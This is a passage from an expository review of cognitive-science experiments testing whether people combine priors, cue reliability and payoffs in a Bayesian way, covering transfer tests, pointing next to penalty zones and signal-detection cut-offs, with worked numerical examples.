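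Now suppose the rival is a rule of thumb that passes with probability 0.7. The ratio is about 1.1, so a pass raises the probability of the Bayesian system from 50% to only 53%. If all three explanations were equally probable at the start, a pass leaves the Bayesian system at 52%, the rule of thumb at 45% and the table at 3%, which nearly rules out the table but barely distinguishes the other two.

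Repeating the test would not help much. Ten independent passes would raise the ratio against the rule of thumb only to about 3.8, and passes on similar tests are unlikely to be independent, since a rule that succeeds on one will tend to succeed on the next. Stronger evidence requires a test that the rule would probably fail. Lippl and colleagues propose probabilistic transfer for this purpose, a stricter criterion based on how a system uses its uncertainty in a new task.

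The value of a pass also depends on the criterion for passing. If people only have to rely less on the blurred cue than on the sharp one when the target is green, a table learner that reuses the blue weight of 0.2 passes easily. Requiring a weight close to 0.69 rules that learner out.

Lin and colleagues add that transfer does not reveal which algorithm the brain uses to approximate Bayesian computation. A sampling algorithm and an exact calculation could both answer 3.5 cm. But they think the pattern of errors in transfer can help narrow down the algorithm.

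An experimenter can also look for the opposite pattern, in which a change temporarily disrupts a Bayesian system but not a table. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, change the prior and the payoffs together so that the best policy stays the same. In problem (b), with a noise SD of 1, suppose that A is at first twice as probable as B, and that later the two are equally probable but A pays double. The best cut-off is −0.35 throughout, so a learner that stores only the cut-off keeps using it. A Bayesian who is told the new payoffs at once but has to learn the new prior from experience will temporarily treat A as both more probable and more valuable, so its cut-off will move to −0.69 and then return. Sohn and Jazayeri found support for the Bayesian strategy in a task about timing intervals but not in one about adjusting to a rotated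 view of one's movements. Lin and colleagues regard this method as a complement to transfer tests.

### Conditions for a clean test

A person must have learned each part before the test, and the experimenter needs evidence of this that does not come from the withheld pair. Otherwise a failure could mean that the person never learned the prior, and the experimenter could not work out what a Bayesian with that person's beliefs should do. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, participants tried to catch a coin thrown into a pond, using five dots that represented splashes. Beforehand, they did a task in which they only had to find the centre of the splashes, and their errors measured how noisy each type of cue was for them. The order mattered because earlier work had found that people's judgements of the centre drift towards a prior they have already learned.

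The experimenter also has to keep the test combination out of training completely, since a table learner needs only some practice with it to form an entry. This is hard to guarantee with people, who may have practiced the combination outside the laboratory. For example, someone who correctly judges how far to trust a dim view of a familiar object may have seen familiar objects in dim light thousands of times. Lin and colleagues also withheld different pairs from different participants, so that their results would not depend on any one pair.

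Feedback should stop when the test begins, and the first responses matter most. Suppose a learner begins the withheld pair with a weight of 0.9 and uses feedback to close a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.69 after every trial. Its average weight over 100 trials would be about 0.71, and an experimenter who looked only at the average would probably call the learner Bayesian. During the test, Lin and colleagues stopped showing where the coin was but still showed scores, which a learner could have used. They therefore compared the first ten trials of the new pair with the last ten and found no significant change in performance.

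Scoring only the first few responses makes the estimate of the cue weight less precise. In the withheld-pair example, if a person's answers scatter by 1 cm around the rule they are following, ten trials give the cue weight with a standard error of about 0.04. That is enough to distinguish 0.69 easily from 0.2, but only barely from 0.6. Removing feedback lets the experimenter use more trials without giving the learner more chances to correct itself.

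The prediction should also be a number, and the experimenter should fix it before seeing the test data, because almost any results would fit some Bayesian model chosen afterwards. Lin and colleagues derive a prediction for each participant in three steps:

1. They measure the person's cue variance in the task without a prior.
2. They calculate the prior variance that the person seems to be using, which is the cue variance × w/(1 − w), where w is the cue weight in training.
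3. They put this prior variance and the variance of the new cue into the formula for the cue weight.

They then divide the person's actual change in weight by the predicted change and call the result the transfer score. It is 1 for a Bayesian who keeps the same beliefs, 0 for someone who doesn't adjust at all, and in between for someone who adjusts too little. For example, if a person's weight for green targets with sharp cues is predicted to fall from 0.9 to 0.69 but only falls to 0.8, the transfer score is about 0.5.

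The score becomes unreliable when the training weight is near 1, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. If a perfect Bayesian has a training weight of 0.9 but the experimenter measures it as 0.95, the inferred prior variance is 76 instead of 36, and the predicted weight for the blurred cue is 0.83 instead of 0.69. The Bayesian correctly moves to 0.69, so the transfer score is about 2.1. The same measurement error with blue targets, where the training weight is 0.5, gives a score of about 1.1. Lin and colleagues suggest that future studies choose priors and cues that keep the weights well below 1.

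## What do people do when the payoffs change?

The best-known experiments on changed payoffs involve pointing. In 2003 the vision scientists Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy had people quickly touch a target on a screen, then penalized them for missing on one side. People adjusted their aim almost perfectly, apparently without practice. In older experiments on judging noisy signals, people had adjusted too little when the payoffs changed.

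### Pointing next to a penalty zone

In the pointing task that Maloney and Zhang describe, a green circle appeared at a random place on a touch screen on each trial, together with one or two red circles. The participant had 700 milliseconds to touch the screen. Touching green earned money and touching red lost money (2.5 and 12.5 cents in one version), and a touch where the circles overlapped did both. Touching the background earned nothing, and a late touch cost a lot.

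People cannot fully control such a fast movement, so the finger lands somewhere near the point they aim at. If they aim at the centre of the green circle, they will sometimes hit the red one, but if they aim further from red, they will miss green more often. The best place to aim depends on how widely their touches scatter.

A version with strips instead of circles is easier to calculate. Suppose that a green strip is 18 mm wide and that a red zone covers its left third and everything further left, which leaves a safe part 12 mm wide. Green earns 100 points, red loses 500, and touches scatter around the aim with an SD of 4 mm. Moving the aim to the right makes touches on red rarer but sends more touches past the right-hand edge of green. At the best aim these two effects cancel out. That point lies to the right of the middle of the safe part by

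distance = (variance of the touches ÷ width of the safe part) × ln(penalty ÷ reward)

which is (16/12) × ln 5, or about 2.1 mm. (The formula ignores the tiny chance of landing beyond the far edge of green.) The choice of aim makes a big difference to the score:

| Aim | Average points per touch |
|---|---|
| Centre of the green strip | −16 |
| Middle of the safe part | 60 |
| 2.1 mm to the right of that middle | 73 |

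As with the cut-off in problem (b), the variance multiplies the logarithm of a ratio of payoffs. Someone with half the scatter should therefore move only about 0.5 mm from the middle of the safe part, a quarter as far.

Participants had practised for several hundred trials with no penalty for touching red. During practice the best aim was the centre of the green circle, so participants could learn how widely their touches scattered but not how far to keep away from red. Trommershäuser and her co-authors then introduced the penalties, randomly mixing six layouts with different distances between the circles. They calculated the best aim for each person in each layout. On average, people's touches landed close to it, with no obvious pattern in the deviations.

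This is a test of whether people can maximise expected payoff, and it barely involves Bayes' rule. People can see the circles, so they don't have to infer a hidden state from a noisy cue. Maloney and Zhang treat the scatter of a person's touches as a prior, because it gives the probability of each possible landing point for any aim. They conclude that people combined this prior, learned in training, with payoffs that were new to them. That would be transfer, but a person could do this without multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

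### At once or by practice?

Participants kept winning and losing money after the penalties began, so they could have used the results to correct their aim step by step, which psychologists call hill climbing. They would eventually have aimed well this way without knowing how widely their own attempts scattered.

If people were hill climbing, their touches should have drifted away from the red region over the first trials of each layout. Trommershäuser and her co-authors found no such drift, and no significant correlation between one trial and the next. The lack of correlation is weak evidence against hill climbing because, as Maloney and Zhang point out, the layouts were in random order, so successive trials usually had different best aim points.

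Todd Hudson, Maloney and Landy ran a stronger test in 2008, in which the payoff depended on timing. Participants first practised reaching a target in a prescribed time, and saw their time after each attempt. In the main experiment they chose their own timing under four payoff schemes. Reaching the target in one time window earned 5 points, and reaching it in another lost 15. People again came close to the best average timing, and their timing showed no obvious trend.

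Hudson and his co-authors then simulated a hill climber with the same variability as each participant. It worked as follows:

1. After a penalty, it moved its intended timing away from the penalty window by three steps.
2. After missing the reward window on the other side, it moved back by one step.
3. Whenever it changed direction, it shortened the step by a quarter, down to a minimum of 1.5 milliseconds.

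The simulated learner ended up with roughly the same average timing as the participants, so the averages alone could not have ruled it out. But the durations of its successive movements were correlated, and people's were not. Its timing also became more variable than in training in 17 of 20 cases, because it kept moving its target, while people's timing stayed as variable as before. These differences are evidence against this particular learner, but someone who needed only two or three trials to find a good timing would show much less correlation and added variability.

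Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, varied the payoff for speed by making the target's value fall steadily to zero over time, at one of two rates. A slower movement is more accurate but earns less for a hit, so the best speed depends on how much accuracy the person gains by slowing down. The performance of 13 of the 16 participants was statistically indistinguishable from the optimum.

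People choose less well when the payoffs are more complicated. In the original pointing task, each layout was symmetrical about the line through the centres of the circles, so the best aim always lay on that line. Participants may have noticed this, in which case they only had to choose how far along the line to aim. Wu, Trommershäuser and colleagues tested this idea in 2006 by using two zones with penalties of different sizes, which moved the best aim off the line of symmetry. People tended to aim too close to the line. Someone who knows their own scatter should be able to find the best aim in an asymmetrical layout too, so these participants seem to have known their scatter but used it only approximately. People also divide their time badly when they have to hit two targets in sequence.

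### Asymmetric payoffs in a visual judgement

A visual judgement comes closer to Bayesian inference than pointing does, because the observer must infer the state of the world from noisy evidence. In *Implicit knowledge of visual uncertainty guides decisions with asymmetric outcomes*, Whiteley and Sahani (2008) gave people a simple visual choice in which the two kinds of error carried different penalties. People's choices were close to optimal.

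The best response in such a task depends on how uncertain the observer is, as well as on which answer looks more probable. In problem (b), suppose the two states are equally probable beforehand, A pays double, and the reading is −0.5. With a noise SD of 1, the probability of A is 27%, so B has the higher expected payoff (0.73 against 0.54). With a noise SD of 2, the probability of A is 44%, so A has the higher expected payoff (0.88 against 0.56). B is more probable in both cases, so an observer who kept track only of which state was more probable, and not how probable it was, could not know when to choose A.

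Whiteley and Sahani's participants came close to the optimum even without immediate feedback. A look-up table learner could have used feedback to acquire one cut-off for clear stimuli and another for noisy ones, and its choices would then have looked like those of an observer who knew about the noise. It could not have learned these cut-offs without feedback. Whiteley and Sahani conclude that people already have flexible representations of uncertainty, which the brain can pass on to the areas that make decisions.

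However, people who follow a much simpler rule, choosing the better-paid answer whenever they feel unsure, will also favour A more often as the noise increases. This shift is in the right direction, but whether it is the right size depends on how they translate their uncertainty into a choice.

The result also has limits. In her doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty, reward, and attention in the Bayesian brain* (2008), Whiteley reports that people combined the payoffs correctly with their uncertainty about a very simple stimulus, but performed below the optimum with highly complex ones. A brain-imaging study in the thesis, using the same kind of task, suggested that payoffs affect a network involved in selecting actions rather than directly affecting sensory processing. This fits the idea that the brain keeps its knowledge of the world separate from its payoffs, although the location of an effect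 is weak evidence about the calculation behind it.

### Cut-offs that move too little

In signal detection experiments, people decide whether a noisy stimulus came from one category or another. When one answer pays more, they usually move their cut-off towards the answer that pays less, and so give the better-paid answer more often, but they move it less than they should. Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil's 1998 work is a standard reference for this finding. Lippl and colleagues cite it among the evidence that humans and other primates often depart from the optimal model in signal detection, and suggest that people may misestimate how frequent the signals are.

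A mistaken prior could explain a cut-off in the wrong place, but not one that moves too little when the payoffs change. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* notes that the prior and the payoffs have additive effects on the best cut-off. In problem (b) with a noise SD of 1, for example, doubling the payoff for A should move the cut-off by 0.35 whether the observer thinks A has a probability of 20% or 80%.

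Overconfidence would reduce the shift in the cut-off. The shift should be proportional to the variance of the noise, so an observer who believes the SD is 0.7 when it is really 1 will move the cut-off only about half as far as they should. This observer is still reasoning by Bayes' rule, but with a mistaken likelihood.

People may care about being right as well as winning points. With a noise SD of 1 and equally probable states, a cut-off at 0 is correct on 84.1% of trials. When A pays double, the best cut-off is correct on only 82.7%, because the observer has to say A on some trials when B is more probable. Someone who dislikes making mistakes will choose a cut-off between the two. In Bayesian terms, this person has different payoffs from the ones the experimenter announced.

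Another possibility is that people dislike giving the same answer over and over. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes an experiment in which memory was nearly useless and people did best to rely on the odds. The paper suggests that participants may have understood this but avoided relying on the odds because it would have meant giving the same answer, "old" or "new", on almost every trial. Its second experiment paid people for correct answers and varied the penalties for errors, to see whether money would overcome this reluctance.

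Moving the cut-off too little also barely lowers the score. In the example with a double payoff for A, the best cut-off earns 1.283 points per trial on average. Moving only half as far earns 1.278, a loss of 0.4%, and not moving at all earns 1.262, a loss of 1.6%. A person would need a great many trials to notice either loss. In the pointing example, by contrast, someone who moved only halfway from the centre of the green strip to the best aim would earn 54 points per touch instead of 73, and someone who stayed at the centre would lose points. Part of the contrast between the two literatures could therefore come from the stakes, because a poor adjustment lowers the score much more in pointing experiments than in many signal-detection experiments.

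Large losses in the pointing tasks give people a good reason to use what they know about the scatter in their own pointing, but they also give a learner a strong signal to learn from. The checks for gradual improvement therefore matter more here than they would in a task with small losses.

### Changed payoffs against changed base rates

Changing the base rate, meaning how often each state occurs, has the same effect on the best cut-off as changing the payoffs. People may under-adjust because they are overconfident about the noise, which should reduce both shifts by the same fraction, or because they want to be right, which should reduce only the shift for payoffs. When A is twice as frequent as B and the payoffs are equal, being right does not conflict with earning points, because moving the cut-off to −0.35 raises accuracy from 84.1% to 85.5%.

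Comparing the measured criterion shifts directly could make people look less sensitive to payoffs than they are, because the changes in base rate and payoffs may differ in size. In the detection experiments in *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026), one group had nine times as many trials with the stimulus as without it, and another group lost five times as much for missing the stimulus as for reporting one that was not there. If the payoffs consist only of these penalties, the best shifts are in the ratio ln 9 to ln 5, or 2.20 to 1.61, so a perfect observer would shift 37% further for the base rate. If correct answers also earned as much as a false alarm costs, the payoff ratio would be only (1 + 5)/(1 + 1) = 3, and the best shift for payoffs would be half of that for the base rate.

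A Bayesian observer should also shift the cut-off further when the evidence is noisier, for both base rates and payoffs. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025) tested this for base rates with 77 autistic and non-autistic people. Participants sorted tilted patterns into two categories, in blocks where one category made up 25% or 75% of the trials. In both groups, the cut-off moved further as the contrast of the patterns fell. An observer who stored one fixed shift for each base rate would not show this. Repeating the test with payoffs would show whether people also adjust a payoff-driven cut-off to the noise.

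Two further experiments tested whether people's beliefs stay the same when payoffs change. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (2023), participants either judged whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference, or reproduced its length. Changing the payoffs biased the judgements but not the reproductions, as expected of an observer who keeps knowledge and payoffs separate. But changing the base rate also biased only the judgements. A Bayesian who has learned that long lines are common should also estimate an uncertain line as slightly longer. These participants seem to have treated the base rate as a reason to favour one answer rather than as information about the line, though a small change in their estimates might be hard to detect.

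The other experiment, in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025), measured confidence. In problem (b), a payoff change should move the cut-off but not the reading at which an observer is least certain, since the two states are still equally probable at 0. A base-rate change should move both by the same amount. In the experiment, both changes affected decisions more than confidence, and the gap was larger for payoffs (a standardised difference of 0.62) than for base rates (0.41). A Bayesian would also show a larger gap for payoffs, but would show none for base rates. Payoffs also changed confidence to some extent, which they would not do for a Bayesian, so people appear to only partly separate what they believe from what they stand to gain.

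### How well do people know their own noise?

To respond correctly to new payoffs without practice, people need a fairly accurate idea of how noisy their perception or movement is. There is good evidence that they have one in some tasks. In *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009) let observers choose the less uncertain of two noisy stimuli before judging it, and found that the observers had a reliable measure of their own uncertainty. Lippl and colleagues describe experiments in which people and animals can give up a large but uncertain reward for a smaller certain one, and do so more often when they are not confident, for instance after a very brief stimulus.

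Other experiments have found large errors. Zhang, Morvan and Maloney (2010), in *Gambling in the Visual Periphery*, first measured how well eight people could see targets of different contrast at different distances from the centre of gaze. Participants then chose which of two targets they would rather attempt, for example a faint one near the centre or a clear one further out. All eight systematically misjudged their own vision, and seven made choices that were inconsistent with one another. The errors cost them between 10% and 18% of their winnings.

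Training may explain some of the difference. In 2008 Mamassian tested people on a timing task they had not practised, and they failed to maximise their winnings, unlike the well-trained participants in Hudson's experiment. Maloney and Zhang suggest that Mamassian's participants knew less about their own timing. If so, people have to learn how variable their responses are, but can then apply that knowledge to new payoffs. Training does not explain all of the difference, because people aimed badly when Wu and colleagues changed only the shape of the payoffs.

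People may also find it hard to use what they learned in training on a different kind of task. *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory* (Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, 2008) compares pointing tasks with economic choices that have the same mathematical structure. People typically come closer to maximising their expected payoff when pointing than when choosing between gambles with stated probabilities. Studies that gave the same people both kinds of problem had conflicting results. According to *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* (2023), one found different biases in the two tasks and another found broadly similar performance. The tasks are hard to compare because the pointing version shows the difficulty as the width of a bar, while the economic version gives a number, so people may read the display differently as well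 as handle the risk differently.

The best explanation of the pointing and timing results is that people store an estimate of their own variability and can apply it to new payoffs, at least after training and when the payoffs have a simple shape. Learned adjustment could explain the results only if it were faster than the hill climber that Hudson and his co-authors simulated. But for these tasks the estimate could be a single number, the typical size of an error. A person could score well by aiming further from the penalty when that number is larger, without representing how probable each landing point is.

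## What do people do when the prior or the reliability of the evidence changes?

People who point at a target next to a penalty zone may need to know only the typical size of their own errors. Changing the prior or the reliability of the cue is a harder test, because the right cue weight depends on two variances, one for the target's usual positions and one for the cue. Three studies tested directly whether people can learn the two variances separately and then combine them in a new pairing. People mostly adjusted in the right direction immediately, but often by too little.

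### A familiar cue with a new prior

In 2014, Sato and Kording ran a test with the same structure as the one that withheld the pairing of green targets with blurred cues. The reliability of each cue depended on a colour, so participants had to learn from experience how far to trust it. They completed 400 trials with one prior, then 200 with a wider or narrower prior and one of the cues missing. The missing cue then returned, and participants responded to it without feedback.

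According to Kiryakova and colleagues, participants immediately weighted the returning cue differently than they had under the first prior. A learner that had stored a weight for that cue in a look-up table would have kept using the old weight, because it could not have learned a new one without feedback.

In an experiment in *Learning Priors for Bayesian Computations in the Nervous System*, the variance of the prior switched only once, after 250 of 500 trials. This gave people long enough to learn the second prior, since earlier results had suggested that they need about 200 trials to learn a variance. An ideal statistician would need fewer, because an SD calculated from 20 target positions is typically off by only about 16%. Kiryakova and colleagues cite evidence that people take longer to learn that a prior has become narrower than that it has become wider. One possible reason is that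 a few distant targets quickly reveal a wider prior, while people can detect a narrower one only by noticing that such targets are absent.

An immediate change of weight is a fairly easy criterion to meet. In the withheld-pair example, someone who borrowed the weight for green targets with sharp cues, or averaged the two practised weights, would also show an immediate change in the right direction. So it also matters how close the weight comes to the Bayesian value, though even a close match could come from a rule of thumb that uses a measure of uncertainty.

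Kiryakova and colleagues describe the performance of Sato and Kording's participants as Bayes-optimal but add that it depended on the instructions. Participants came closer to the optimum if they knew that the cue could have one of two levels of variance and that the level would sometimes change.

### A noisier cue than any in training

Kiryakova and colleagues made the task harder by having participants learn two priors at once and then use a cue that was noisier than any they had practised with. A white octopus hid on the left of the screen and a black one on the right. One stayed close to its usual place, while the other strayed further. On each trial, participants saw eight dots scattered around the hidden octopus and moved a net to where they thought it was. A red dot then showed the octopus's true position.

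For the first 900 of the 1,500 trials, the dots had an SD of either 0.6% or 3% of the screen's width. Clouds with an SD of 6% then joined the other two kinds. The average position of eight dots has only an eighth of the variance of a single dot, so the formula for the cue weight gives these optimal values:

| Prior | Tight cloud (SD 0.6%) | Medium cloud (SD 3%) | New cloud (SD 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
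| Narrow, if its SD is 1% | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Narrow, if its SD is 1.3% | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Wide, SD 2.5% | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The narrow prior has two rows because the paper gives its SD as 1% when describing the stimuli and 1.3% when reporting the results. With either value, someone who had learned the priors should give the new cloud about 0.3 less weight than the medium cloud, for both octopuses.

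On average, the 26 participants in the first experiment gave the new cloud slightly less weight than the medium one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.103). If people were using the feedback to fill in new entries in a table, one would expect the weight on the new cloud to fall with practice over the last two blocks, but it did not. However, each octopus appeared with the new cloud on only 100 trials, and people had been slow to lower their weight on the medium cloud, so a slow learner might not have had time to improve.

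In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told 12 new participants that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area while the other moved around quite a bit. This group gave the new cloud significantly less weight than the medium one (p = 0.034), whereas the difference in the first group was not significant. A direct comparison of the two groups showed that the hint mainly affected the new cloud, lowering its weight relative to the medium cloud (p = 0.011).

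The hint about the priors changed how people treated a new cloud, which is a little surprising. Kiryakova and colleagues suggest that the hint may have freed attention and memory, because participants no longer had to discover that the two octopuses behaved differently.

Neither result is strong evidence. The red dot appeared after every trial, including those with the new cloud, so participants could have learned directly how to respond to that cloud. The samples were also small, particularly the second. Because participants gave too much weight to both the medium and the new cloud, the difference between the two weights was smaller than the prediction in the table and harder to detect. Kiryakova and colleagues acknowledge that their first experiment may have lacked the statistical power to detect it.

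### Trusting the dots too much

In both experiments, the weights for the medium and new clouds were far above the optimum. A third experiment, with another 12 people, included all three clouds from the start, so participants did not have to transfer anything. They gave the most scattered cloud less weight than the medium one (p = 0.005), but their weights were still mostly too high. A failure to transfer therefore cannot fully explain why people relied so heavily on the dots.

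Another possibility is that people had not learned the priors. To check this, Kiryakova and colleagues included some trials without dots, in which participants had to guess where the octopus was. In the first experiment, the guesses had a median SD of 1.4% for the narrow prior and 2.5% for the wide one, which the researchers considered close to the true values. For the narrow prior, the match is close only if the true SD was 1.3% rather than 1%. The guesses are also indirect evidence at best, because a Bayesian who wanted to catch the octopus would put the net in the middle of the prior every time. In the third experiment, the two SDs were 2.2% and 2.6%, so those participants may not have learned that one prior was much narrower.

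People might also rely too much on the dots because doing so barely reduces their earnings. If someone gives the most scattered cloud a weight that is 0.3 too high, the SD of their errors rises by 17% with the wide prior and by 27% with the narrow one (taking the narrow prior's SD as 1%). Kiryakova and colleagues reject this explanation because participants earned noticeably less than an ideal observer would have, especially with the narrow prior.

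In the best-fitting of the paper's three models, people consider only their own error in judging the centre of the dots and overlook that the centre may itself be some way from the octopus. For the most scattered cloud, this distance has an SD of 6/√8, or about 2.1% of the screen's width. Suppose someone judges the centre with an SD of 1%. With the wide prior, counting only that error gives a cue weight of 6.25/(6.25 + 1) = 0.86, while counting the distance as well gives 0.53. However, people relied on the dots even more than this model predicts, and only 12 people had done the extra task needed to compare the models.

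Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, propose a similar blind spot. They asked people to judge the average orientation of an array of striped patterns, and hypothesize that people allow for noise in early vision but not for noise that arises later, when they combine pieces of information that vary or conflict. This differs slightly from the octopus model, in which people know how badly they average dots and so are not blind to noise from combining information.

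These departures from the optimum also persist when people repeat a task. In *Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making*, 35 people twice did a task with two priors and two cues. Their average cue weight was 0.63 the first time and 0.65 the second. On both occasions, people relied more on the cue when it was reliable or the prior was wide, but the weights differed significantly from the optimum in three of the four conditions.

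### How far people adjust

People who trust the dots too much in general will give them the wrong weight in a new pairing, even if they transfer what they know perfectly. Lin and colleagues designed the transfer score to account for this. It divides the observed change in cue weight by the change predicted from the person's own estimated prior and cue noise, so someone who relies too heavily on the dots throughout can still score 1.

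In their first experiment with the coin and the splashes, one of the two throwers was more accurate than the other. During practice, each participant saw each thrower with only one kind of splash. For example, the accurate thrower might always produce tight splashes and the inaccurate one scattered splashes. In the test, one of the throwers also appeared with the other kind of splash. Participants had practised with that thrower and with that kind of splash, but never with the two together.

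Lin and colleagues expected transfer to be worse when people learned two priors at the same time, because this should strain memory more. One group practised the throwers in sequence, with 200 trials for each, and another practised both in a random mix. The average transfer score was 0.59 for priors learned in sequence and 0.46 for priors learned together. With 48 people in each group, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33). The experimenters tested a second sample of 159 people to check the result, and the median scores were 0.52 and 0.50.

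People therefore made about half the adjustment that their behaviour in training implied. In both samples the scores, taken together, were significantly above 0 and significantly below 1. But individuals varied a lot, and in the second sample the middle half of the scores spanned about 0.7.

People probably did not learn the right response from the score on the screen. In the first sample, participants saw their total rise after every successful catch in the test. In the second, they saw the total only once every 15 trials, yet the transfer scores were about the same.

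A person could also reuse a weight learned in practice. The optimal weights are 0.46 for the accurate thrower with tight splashes, 0.62 for the inaccurate thrower with scattered splashes, and 0.91 for the inaccurate thrower with tight splashes. Someone who had practised the first two pairs and then faced the third might reuse the 0.46 learned for tight splashes. Their weight would fall from 0.62 to 0.46 when it should rise to 0.91, for a transfer score of about −0.5. For participants with the opposite training pairs, the same strategy would overshoot and give a score above 2. Lin and colleagues found no such pattern in the second sample, where the scores did not depend significantly on the thrower, the splashes or the combination of the two.

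From the raw cue weights alone, transfer would seem to have failed, because the weights for the new pairs did not differ significantly between tight and scattered splashes in either sample. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the wide differences between people, which were already present in training. Each participant was given only one new pair, so these differences could easily hide the effect of the splashes.

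### Inside and outside the practised range

The second experiment used only the inaccurate thrower and three kinds of splash. One group practised with the tightest and the most scattered splashes and then faced medium ones, which were inside the practised range (interpolation). The other group practised with the tightest and the medium splashes and then faced the most scattered ones, which were outside the practised range (extrapolation).

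In the first sample of 75 people, the median transfer score was 0.85 for interpolation and 0.35 for extrapolation, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). In a second sample of 164 people, the scores were 0.84 and 0.40, and the difference was significant (p = 0.02).

Lin and colleagues describe the adjustment as suboptimal in both groups, but the shortfall for interpolation was not significant in either sample. The data also don't show that people adjusted perfectly, because the middle half of the interpolation scores in the second sample spanned 1.39, more than the distance between no transfer and perfect transfer.

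The spread arose partly because people relied almost entirely on the splashes. The extrapolation group's median weights in training were 0.99 and 0.98, and at weights this high, small errors change the transfer score a lot. Suppose someone's weight for medium splashes is 0.98. The most scattered splashes have 6.25 times the variance, so if the person's cue noise grows in proportion, the predicted new weight is 0.89. If the actual new weight is 0.93, the transfer score is 0.54. But if the training weight is mismeasured as 0.97, the score is 0.30, and if it is mismeasured as 0.99, the score is 1.2. Lin and colleagues took several steps to limit this problem, such as excluding participants with extreme values. The two samples gave similar results, which makes it less likely that chance errors produced the difference between the groups, but a bias in the score could affect both samples in the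 same way.

If the difference is real, it counts against the idea that people had a correct model of the whole task, since a Bayesian with such a model should transfer equally well in both cases. The new splashes were also partly familiar, because every participant had judged the centre of each kind of splash on 30 trials before meeting the thrower, and had seen the right answer each time. They had a chance to learn how hard scattered splashes are to average, but they did not fully apply that knowledge when they had to combine the splashes with a prior.

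Lin and colleagues suggest that people may learn a mapping from splashes to approximate posteriors, a kind of amortised inference that works well within the range they have practised and less well outside it. In their tests, a Bayesian model fitted the data better than models in which people use a straight-line rule or remember individual coin positions. Partial transfer could also come from Bayesian calculation with mistaken beliefs. For instance, someone might underestimate how unreliable the scattered splashes are once there is a coin to find.

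People might also mix their estimate of the current cue's reliability with estimates from recent cues, which would make them treat different clouds too similarly. In *Using the past to estimate sensory uncertainty*, four experiments on changing visual noise found such an effect. But signals from four or five seconds earlier had only about 5% of the influence of the current signal, which seems far too little to explain a transfer score of 0.4.

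### A prior on the screen

The octopus and coin tasks require people to learn a prior, remember it and combine it with the cue, so a poor result could come from any of these steps. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, removed the first two by displaying the prior. On each trial, 24 participants saw a line of a hundred dots, which stood for children in a courtyard. One child had thrown a ball straight ahead, and participants had to say who had thrown it from where it landed. The landing point was the cue, and longer throws were less accurate. The dots showed the prior. Every child was equally likely to have thrown the ball, so the thrower was more likely to be standing where the dots were dense.

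The prior changed from trial to trial. In training, the dots always formed a bell curve with one of eight widths and a random centre, and participants saw which child had thrown the ball. They then split into three groups for the test. One group continued with bell curves, another had single-peaked priors of other shapes, and the last had mostly two-peaked priors. The second and third groups therefore had to use kinds of prior they had not practised. During the test, all participants learned only whether they had found the right child.

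People relied more on the ball after short throws and when the prior was wide, as Bayes' rule requires. But their weights were not optimal, even though they could see the whole prior, so trouble learning or remembering a prior cannot explain every departure from the optimum.

Two-peaked priors are especially useful for testing whether people just take a weighted average of the evidence and the centre of the prior. If a ball lands midway between two groups of children, that average falls in the gap, where there may be hardly any children. In an example that Acerbi and colleagues plot, the responses to central balls fell into two clusters instead. People seem to have chosen one group or the other, as a Bayesian would, though a person could also do this by looking for a nearby crowd.

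To compare performance across priors, Acerbi and colleagues divided each response's chance of finding the right child by the best possible chance. This measure did not differ significantly between the three groups, or between short and long throws. According to *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, people who have to learn the prior from experience need a few hundred trials if it is a bell curve, but if it has two peaks they may need thousands, or still perform below the optimum after hundreds. The comparison suggests that people can use a complicated prior reasonably well when it is shown to them, and that the main difficulty is learning it.

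Participants also took longer to start moving when the posterior was wider, which suggests that they were sensitive to how much uncertainty remained after the throw. However, people could respond more slowly to a harder problem without representing the posterior.

Acerbi and colleagues then compared 24 models of how people might fall short of optimal performance. In the best-fitting model, people slightly misjudge the cue's reliability, estimate the prior with some error, occasionally lapse, and use a noisy version of the posterior. The results were evidence against probability matching, in which people choose one position at random from the posterior, and against averaging several such positions. But every model calculated a posterior by Bayes' rule, so the comparison can show which kind of imperfect Bayesian model fits best, but not whether people are Bayesian.

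### Why the results differ

| Test | Prior | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and Kording | Learned, one after another | Familiar cue with the second prior | Weights changed at once |
| Kiryakova and colleagues, no hint | Two learned together | Noisier cloud than in training | No significant drop in weight |
| Kiryakova and colleagues, with hint | Two learned together | Noisier cloud than in training | Significant drop, but weights too high |
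| Lin and colleagues, two throwers | Two learned, in sequence or together | Familiar splashes with the other thrower | About half the predicted change |
| Lin and colleagues, one thrower | One learned | Splashes inside the practised range | Transfer scores of 0.85 and 0.84 |
| Lin and colleagues, one thrower | One learned | Splashes outside the practised range | Transfer scores of 0.35 and 0.40 |
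| Acerbi and colleagues | Displayed | New priors, some with new shapes | Right direction, below the optimum |

People seem to have more trouble adjusting when the cue is noisier than any they have practised with, but an unfamiliar cue is not a problem in itself. In the coin task, people made only about half the predicted adjustment with familiar splashes, and did better with unfamiliar splashes that lay inside the practised range. So the familiarity of the cue may not explain why Sato and Kording's participants adjusted while the uninstructed octopus hunters did not.

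Having two priors may also make people adjust less. People who had practised with two throwers adjusted less than people who had practised with one and then saw splashes inside the practised range. Learning the priors in sequence did not help significantly, so if two priors are harder, the difficulty may be in keeping them apart afterwards. However, the two coin experiments differed in other ways, including the much higher training weights in the second.

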